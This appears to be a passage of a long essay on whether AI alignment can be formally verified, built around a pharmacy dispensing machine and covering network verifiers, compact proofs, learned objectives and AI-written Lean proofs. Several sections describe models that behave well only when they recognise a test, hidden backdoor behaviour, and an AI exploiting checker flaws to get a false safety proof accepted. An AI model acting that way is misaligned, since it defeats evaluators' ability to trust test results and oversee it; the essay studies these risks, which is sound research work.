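The bound of 400 mg is correct but too loose to be useful. It combines the h₁ of a child who weighs 30 kg with the h₂ of a child who weighs 25 kg or less. A better verifier keeps track of how each neuron depends on the weight. In this range h₁ always equals w − 10, and h₂ is never less than w − 25, so

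dose ≤ 20 × (w − 10) − 20 × (w − 25) = 300.

If straight-line bounds like these are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one below 25 kg, where h₂ is zero, and one above 25 kg, where h₂ equals w − 25. Splitting can be slow because the number of cases can double with each extra neuron.

The strongest tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately simple entry that used straight-line bounds without splitting proved only 544, although it also ran without a graphics processor.

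Many of the problems involve checking whether an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel changes slightly. Others are about whether a controller keeps an aircraft stable, or whether a network's predictions for a power grid stay within the grid's limits. The field has made clear progress on small networks. One set of 186 problems concerns networks of 300 neurons that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. These originally took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve them all within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

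In one set of problems, which is closer to the pharmacy, a small network sorts sentences, including questions to medical chatbots, into two classes. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier must show that the network gives the same answer everywhere in a box around a sentence and its rewordings. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. The proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and another rewording might fall outside the box.

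The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and classifies images. The benchmark devoted to vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, uses networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion. It is also harder to choose which inputs to check for a language model. For an image, a small range of pixel values is a natural choice, but there is no equally obvious range of variations on a patient's question.

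*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that methods for tracking whole sets of inputs had not been made to work on pretrained transformers, even for proofs about their outputs. Researchers often observe a mechanism inside these networks, such as one that continues a repeated pattern, on a single input. The paper proves the narrower result that the mechanism works throughout a small region around that input.

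Verifiers are also software, so they can contain mistakes. In a competition between verifiers, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from one high-ranking tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner and none from the runner-up. The runner-up's developers built it in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. Rounding is another complication because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while computers round them. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof for every property a tool claims to have verified, so that nobody has to trust the tool.

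### Short proofs from understanding a network

The most direct way to prove a network's average accuracy is to run it on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) chose a task small enough for this and then looked for shorter proofs. They trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs.

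Each network finds the largest number in a list by giving larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copying the number that gets the most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Once these facts are known, a proof can use them to avoid checking most inputs. For example, one proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst possible order.

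| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation and check still fewer cases | 2 million | 70.2% |

A mistaken explanation of how the network works can weaken the bound, but it can't make the proof wrong. A program calculates the bound from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the result is valid for any network of this design, whether or not it works as the researchers think. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to grade explanations of networks, since a good explanation should give a tight bound with a short proof.

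The main obstacle is the part of a network that nobody can explain. It may have little effect in practice, but a proof must allow for the worst way its effects could combine. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how, in principle, to build a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's internal activity as a combination of simpler features. If a layer can multiply an existing error by at most K, and the description of that layer adds an error of at most δ, then

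error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + δ.

If K is 2 and δ is 0.01, the bound after 30 layers is about 10 million. The actual error might be tiny, but the proof can't establish that.

Better explanations of how a network works can help prove more about it. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* cites a 2025 result on networks that had learned group operations, such as adding hours on a clock face, where a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length. In related work, Hadad and colleagues used network verifiers to find small parts of a network that provably agree with the whole over a region of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both lines of research still work only on small models.

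### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that a weaker kind of guarantee might avoid the problem of accumulating errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has worked on one. In 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed that an estimate could treat quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection between them, and then account for it.

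Suppose a network has 10,000 unexplained parts, and each may shift the network's output up or down by 0.01. A proof must allow for a total shift of 100, because the parts might all push the same way. If the shifts are independent, their total will typically be about 1. An estimate that assumes independence could therefore be informative even when the bound from a proof is too loose to be useful.

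But such an estimate may be too low, because the parts might push the same way for a reason nobody has noticed. This is most worrying if training has produced a network that behaves well except in rare circumstances. ARC's researchers hope to find methods that account for any such structure, but they have no proof that this is possible for every network.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested a practical version in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). They estimated how often a small transformer would produce a particular output when that output was too rare to measure by random sampling. One method fitted a probability distribution to the network's internal activity and extrapolated from it. Another searched for inputs that made the output more likely, then corrected the estimate for having searched. Both methods were more accurate than random sampling,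 and the search was more accurate than the extrapolation. The results are useful for measuring rare failures, but they give only modest support to the idea of replacing examples with an analysis of the network's structure.

Later in 2025, ARC adopted the more concrete goal of predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as efficiently as by running it on random inputs. Hilton's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how far away that goal still is. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC's researchers thought they more or less fully understood one with 32 parameters, but they could not fully explain one with 432 despite substantial effort.

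### Outputs that a language model should never produce

A claim that a language model will never write a certain thing is usually false. The model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which is never zero. Every sequence of those words therefore has some probability, unless engineers cut off unlikely words. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) points out that common alignment training lowers the probability of harmful outputs without reducing it to zero.

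This doesn't make the model dangerous in itself. If each word of a ten-word lethal instruction has a probability of one in a million, the whole instruction has a probability of 1 in 10⁶⁰, and nobody will ever see it. But the only true safety claim about such a model is a bound on the probability that it gives lethal advice. The bound has to cover every way of giving that advice and hold for the inputs people actually use, including those an attacker has chosen to make such advice likely.

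Proofs about every possible message exist for very small models. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) give an algorithm that can prove that a model's output after a certain fixed text will stay the same whatever a user adds, up to a given length. They tested it on a transformer with a single layer. When the added text is long, doubling its length multiplies the computation by roughly eight. A pharmacy could use such a proof to show that a chatbot will always refer people to the pharmacist, but only if the chatbot gives the same reply whatever they write.

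### What counts as a network's objective

A developer knows the objective she trained a network on, because she wrote it down or trained a reward model to represent it. The learned objective is the goal, if any, that the trained network actually pursues. Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew attention to the difference in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), warning that a network might learn a different goal that only correlated with the intended one during training.

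In a 2022 paper, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. They had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but during training, going right had earned the same reward.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score highly on an objective represented explicitly inside it. This definition is easy to apply to a traditional chess program, because an engineer can point to the scoring rule and the search in its code. A trained network has only weights, and researchers have no agreed test for whether they represent an objective explicitly. A network might also steer towards the same result in many situations through a collection of habits, without a scoring rule. Such a network would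 not meet the definition but could be just as dangerous.

Other definitions rely on how a system responds. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues describe agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, scores how well a given goal predicts what a system does. Roughly, the score is the average of

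log( probability of the act if the system pursues the goal / probability by chance ).

Suppose a dispensing machine repeatedly chooses between two drugs, and we score each goal it might have by how much better than chance a model of a machine with that goal predicts its choices. If the model for health gives each actual choice a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.5 by chance, health scores ln 1.8, or about 0.59, per choice. If the healthier drug was also the more profitable one every time, the goal of raising the shop's takings gets the same score. The machine's choices therefore don't show which of the two goals it has, and human behaviour leaves human values ambiguous for much the same reason.

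People can experiment on a machine far more freely than on a pharmacist. They can copy it, show it thousands of invented prescriptions and make the healthier drug the cheaper one. This separates the two goals if someone has thought of both and the machine treats the invented prescriptions like real ones. Such experiments don't provide a definition that would let someone prove that a network has a particular objective and no other.

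### A finite test for a rational machine

Certification becomes much easier if people know the form of the machine's objective. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that always chooses the best acts by its own reward function. That function is a weighted sum of features that the robot shares with the human tester, who doesn't know the weights. The robot is aligned if, from every situation, it does as well by the human's reward function as any policy could.

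For example, suppose ibuprofen gives 5 points of pain relief and paracetamol gives 3. Ibuprofen adds k points of bleeding risk, where k is a whole number that depends on the patient, and paracetamol adds none. The pharmacist cares equally about a point of relief and a point of risk. She gives ibuprofen if k is 0 or 1, gives paracetamol if k is 3 or more, and has no preference if k is 2.

The machine's reward function is u × relief − v × risk. It prefers ibuprofen exactly when

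2u > k × v.

The pharmacist needs to ask about only two patients.

| Patient | Correct answer | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | Ibuprofen | 2u > v |
| k = 3 | Paracetamol | 3v > 2u |

Together, these answers show that u and v are both positive and that 2u/v lies between 1 and 3. The machine must therefore make an acceptable choice for every patient, whatever the value of k. A machine with u and v both zero would have no preference in either case and would fail.

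In the general test, each comparison between a best act and a worse one likewise gives an inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy, and the tester drops any inequality that follows from the others. In a small navigation task, two questions were enough. Brown and colleagues also proved that two environments are enough to test for approximate alignment across infinitely many others, if the tester can design the two and see the robot's whole policy in each. The environments can differ in their actions and the consequences of those actions, but they must have the same states and reward function.

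A misaligned machine can pass the test if its reward function contains a feature that the tester has left out. Suppose the dispensing machine's reward function also includes profit. If both drugs in the test are equally profitable, the machine may give both correct answers and later choose a worse drug that brings in more profit. The test also fails if the machine's answers don't determine its actions, because it could then answer correctly and act on different preferences.

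A tester who can see only a robot's actions can't certify its alignment exactly. The robot may choose at random, so one correct action doesn't prove that it would never act differently in the same situation. Brown and colleagues developed shorter tests for this case, but a misaligned robot can pass them.

The human may also be unable to write down her reward function. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues instead built tests from a person's choices between pairs of routes. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one used only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, a test was right 72 per cent of the time.

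These results show that certifying an objective is possible in principle. To apply them to a large language model, engineers would need to know which features its objective depends on and that its behaviour consistently follows that objective, but training establishes neither.

### When a system can recognise a test

Without that knowledge, testers have to rely on behaviour, and a system may behave differently when it notices signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved a theorem about this problem under three assumptions:

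- The testers see only a finite set of interactions.
- A system's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested.
- There are two possible systems that behave identically in all the tested interactions but differently elsewhere.

Every test result is then as likely from one system as from the other, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart. Testing can identify only a class of systems that behave alike under test. The theorem holds whether alignment means having the right reward function, the right preferences or the right rules.

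The proof is short because it relies mostly on the third assumption. Any finite test leaves this kind of gap if the range of possible systems is wide enough, even if none of them can recognise a test. Recognition makes the gap harder to close, because a dispensing machine that behaves well whenever it sees a test patient's name will pass such tests whether there are ten or a million. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility result. If engineers had good reason to rule out the second system, passing the tests could be strong evidence for the first.

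He also built an example by fine-tuning a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when the prompt only implied the same intention. This shows that standard training methods can produce such a system, but not how often they do so when nobody intends it.

Realistic tests can limit the difference. Let I be the amount of information, in nats, that a system's observations give about whether it is in a test or in real use. If the two are equally likely, Santos-Grueiro's bound implies that

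difference in the probability of any act ≤ √(2 × I).

If a machine can use two equally common signs to guess correctly 55 per cent of the time whether it is being tested, I is about 0.005, and the probability of any act can differ by at most 10 percentage points between testing and use. If it guesses correctly 90 per cent of the time, the bound is about 86 points, which gives little protection.

The average difference can be small even if the machine fails disastrously in rare cases. Suppose one real prescription in a million contains a combination of drugs that never appears in the tests. This gives the machine almost no information on average, so the bound is small, but the machine could still release a lethal dose every time it saw that combination.

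Santos-Grueiro suggests that testers need evidence from inside the system as well as from its behaviour. They would then have to show that this internal evidence corresponds to reliably good conduct, not just good conduct under test, and how to do that is an open problem. Under common cryptographic assumptions, someone can build certain models with hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection would find. Because the behaviour is hidden deliberately, this result doesn't show that ordinary training would hide an objective so well.

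## Whether the obstacle is the proof or the specification

Until recently, proofs about software took so much work that few people asked for them. CompCert, a compiler that its developers proved correct, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). AI systems can now write some proofs of this kind in hours or days. If the amount of work was the main obstacle to proving an AI system aligned, such a proof should be getting closer, but faster proof-writing will help much less if nobody can state what to prove.

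### Proofs written by machines

AI suits this work because, as Tegmark and Omohundro argued, nobody has to trust the author of a proof that a program can check. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq, do this checking. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes ARIA's 2026 call for verified software: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, while a similar job had taken three specialists five months.

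The most striking results are in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, largely unsupervised. Anthropic had expected the job to take several years.

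Wiles had already found that argument, but nobody had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers from 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct a day later. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand the whole proof. A proof about an AI system might also be too long for anyone to read, and this case suggests that people could still have good reason to accept it.

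In October, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in verifying programs, reported results for ordinary software. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude wrote formal specifications based on existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to see whether it fails. It then proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs, which Rocq checked, are about the compiled instructions that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

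One of the bugs Claude found was a counter that could fall below zero. Suppose a dispensing machine prints labels with room for 40 letters and uses a 32-bit counter to track the space left. If the counter is at 0 and the program subtracts 1, the counter jumps to 4,294,967,295, and the program keeps writing past the end of the label into memory that might hold the next patient's dose. A tester would have to try a drug name that triggers the fault, while a proof would show that the counter is at least 1 before every subtraction, whatever the name.

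Each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions that its proof describes. The method also works only on single-threaded programs for one type of processor, RISC-V, in a model of Linux. Within those limits this is real progress, and more secure software would make it easier to contain an AI system. But the proofs don't concern any AI system's aims. The same is true of Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build provably correct software for running language models. It could prove that one customer's messages never leak to another, but not that the model's answers are good.

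### What a checked proof still trusts

Anyone who relies on a Lean proof trusts Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that checks the logic. According to the developers' timeline, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July 2026, which showed that the kernel could accept a false proof. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced this to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anyone can derive any statement. The developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

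The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) explains that the kernel had not fully checked a certain kind of nested data type. An independent checker called Nanoda did not have this bug. But Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that Nanoda also accepted the false disproof, because Kumar had exploited a separate bug in it.

Using several checkers therefore protects much better against accidents than against an adversary. Independent failures rarely coincide, but an AI that has found a flaw in each checker can write a proof that exploits them all. People who want an AI to prove its own safety would have to consider this, because the AI might try to get the proof accepted whether or not it was valid.

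When Lean's developers and users checked the Riemann proof, they guarded against such tricks by running several checkers on a copy from which they had removed any code that could interfere with the check. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. This leaves much less room for a mistake, but people still have to trust whatever checked those proofs and the computers that ran them.

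The kernel is also only part of the software that people rely on. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how researchers at Trail of Bits made Lean display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. They exploited a flaw in how Lean cuts up pieces of text, which happens outside the kernel. In another case, ten AI agents wrote a file compression library in Lean and proved it correct. Later testing, described in *who watches the watchers*, found two bugs. One was in a part of the program that had no specification, and the other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs had assumed was correct.

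A proof may also describe something slightly different from the program people run. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. A pharmacy could use it to confirm that its chatbot runs the model that inspectors tested. FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and working code. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the team doesn't promise that all three match, and that someone has to read the Lean statements to check.

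### Stating what to prove

Mathematicians face a mild version of the specification problem. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim in a file, but it can't confirm that the claim is the Riemann Hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out. Someone had to compare Alpöge's claim with the version in Mathlib and check that he had not assumed the answer. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

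That comparison was manageable because the hypothesis is short. It says that every zero of a certain function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of ½. Mathematicians agreed on what to prove without having a proof. Programmers often have no agreed statement to start from. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that when the company used Claude to verify its cryptography, writing the definitions and claims that people must trust was harder than writing the proofs.

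Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that measured how much stated rules help a model find bugs. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs that had contained 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. When the model tried to prove informally that the code was correct, it found all 21 bugs if the researchers told it the rules, but only 8 if it had to infer them. When it did a code review instead, it found 20 with the rules and 11 without them.

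Models are getting better at inferring such rules. When reviewing code without being given the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, because the newer models could recall most of the bugs that became public before 2025. But Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled. A model can infer a programmer's intentions from the code around a bug, and the researchers could check each answer against the corrected program. They would have no equivalent reference for checking what a model infers about harm in a pharmacy.

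### Whether anyone can describe the world well enough

A proof about patients needs a world model as well as a specification. In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that for most of the AI threats people fear, nobody will have a good enough model in the near term. He discussed the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 with formally verified software. The guarantee covered faults in the program's design, but not whether the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

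Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson pointed out that one of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need accurate initial data about the patient. Researchers at Google spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that level of detail would need a million times as much storage.

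Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used tool for testing software, objects to the framework itself. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that someone who proves a system safe within a world model has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because they still have to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that effort working out directly what could go wrong. He also thinks neural networks are far too large to verify directly.

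Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, replied that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 40. Engineers can therefore allow for what they don't know, as long as the range they choose includes the true value.

Her reply works well for some medical questions. Suppose a patient takes a dose every six hours, and her body clears half of the drug it contains in h hours. Just after a dose, the number of doses in her body is at most

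1 + 2^(−6/h) + 2^(−12/h) + … = 1 / (1 − 2^(−6/h)).

| Hours to clear half the drug | Most doses in the body at once |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 3.4 |
| 24 | 6.3 |

If four doses at once are safe and every patient clears half the drug within 12 hours, the engineer can prove that nobody reaches a dangerous level. She doesn't need to simulate their cells or measure h for each patient. But a man with failing kidneys might take 24 hours to clear half the drug and reach 6.3 doses. The engineer could protect him by halving everybody's dose, but that might be too weak to help the others. She also has to know beforehand that such patients exist and that this drug's danger depends on the amount in the body.

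Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro replied that the proposal never required such a proof. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the synthesiser would only have to prove that it makes nothing else.

This is a good answer for a machine with a limited job. Pharmacists could approve drug combinations in the same way, and an engineer could prove that a dispensing machine dispenses only the combinations on their list. Experts must still judge what is safe, and the lists get long. 1,000 drugs can be combined into about 500,000 pairs and more than 8 trillion sets of five. A patient who needs a set that nobody has examined would have to wait for a pharmacist, who might not know whether it was safe.

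Omohundro largely agrees with the critics about the size of neural networks, and doesn't expect anyone to verify large transformers directly. He proposes gatekeepers that check each action before it affects the world. This avoids having to prove things about a trained network, but the gatekeeper then needs a specification for every kind of action it allows. A gatekeeper for drug doses is easy to imagine, but nobody has shown how to write one for conversation, where it would have to rule out every message that could manipulate the reader.

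The two sides also disagree about what people could do with powerful AI that only solves formal problems and supplies proofs. Omohundro thinks such tools could solve any problem people want solved. Hatfield-Dodds replies that someone would soon turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. He also doubts that hand-written software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, gatekeepers would have to protect every dangerous device against agents that somebody else built.

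Hatfield-Dodds has also said that monitoring would be pointless if people had a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of anyone who promises certainty about the world, but it doesn't apply to a conditional guarantee, because a monitor can detect signs that the conditions no longer hold. He supports AI tools that write verified software, as long as nobody treats them as a substitute for other safety research, so the October results fit both his view and Omohundro's.

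### Three specifications for one machine

The dispensing machine could come with any of three guarantees.

| Specification | Who can write it | What a proof would cover | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program never reads or writes outside its own memory | A programmer, in much the same words for most programs | Every input, on a computer that works as described | A lethal dose that the program calculates without a memory error |
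| No order exceeds the maximum dose in the table | A pharmacist, who fills in the table, and an engineer, who writes the rule | Every order, whatever the learned policy proposes | The wrong drug, a wrong entry in the table, or too many doses in a day |
| The machine does not harm the patient | Nobody so far | Patients whose bodies and behaviour fit the world model | Unknown reactions, and harms that the definition leaves out |

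AI has made the first much easier to prove. The second was already easy, since the dose check needs only two cases. A better prover can't help with the third until somebody defines harm.

Knowing more medicine would not be enough to define it. Suppose a cancer patient has six good months left without treatment. With treatment she would have nine months, but she would feel sick for four of them. If a month of sickness is worth w good months to her, the treatment gives her

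5 + 4w

good months instead of 6. It benefits her if w is more than 0.25 and harms her if w is less. For a patient with w at 0.5 the treatment is worth 7 months, and for one with w at 0.1 it is worth 5.4. Their bodies respond identically, so even a perfect simulation of every cell would not show whether the machine should give them the drug.

The machine could ask each patient for her own value of w. But someone would have to decide whether to accept the answer of a patient who is frightened, depressed or under pressure from her family. Specifying "do what she chooses" avoids the calculation, but the engineer then has to define a free and informed choice.

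### Learning what counts as harm

If nobody can write the third specification, a machine might learn it from people. It could study ten years of a pharmacist's records, work out which prescriptions she considered harmful, and write a formal definition of harm. Another AI could then prove that the machine never does anything that meets this definition.

The ambiguity of values arises again at the first step. Suppose every prescription she refused would have endangered the patient and also led to a complaint. The records would then fit "harm is danger to the patient" and "harm is whatever leads to a complaint" equally well. Even a machine correctly proven to avoid harm under the second definition might give a dangerous drug to a man who lives alone and has nobody to complain for him.

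Each kind of case missing from the records doubles the number of possible definitions, because it may be harmful or harmless. If 20 kinds are missing, about a million definitions (2²⁰) fit everything the pharmacist did. The machine must also work out which of the prescriptions she approved were mistakes, and her behaviour alone can't settle that. A cautious machine could refer all 20 unfamiliar kinds of cases to her, but like any machine that relies on a mentor, it would then be only as safe as her answers.

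People could also inspect the learned definition before using it in a proof. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who founded the verification company Proofcraft, warn that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. A few lines about memory are easy to read, but a definition of harm might be a neural network that nobody can read, so the pharmacist would have to test its outputs instead. If she reviewed 3,000 harmful treatments and the definition forbade them all, she could be 95 per cent confident that it permits fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful treatments of that kind.

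The certificate as a whole would then be no stronger than her test, however rigorous the proof. It could be much weaker if the machine ranks treatments by some other measure, such as how fast they relieve pain. Suppose it considers 9,000 harmful treatments for severe pain, and the definition of harm wrongly permits nine of them. If those nine are overdoses that work faster than anything safe, the machine will choose one of them every time, and its proof that it has done no harm will still be valid under that definition.
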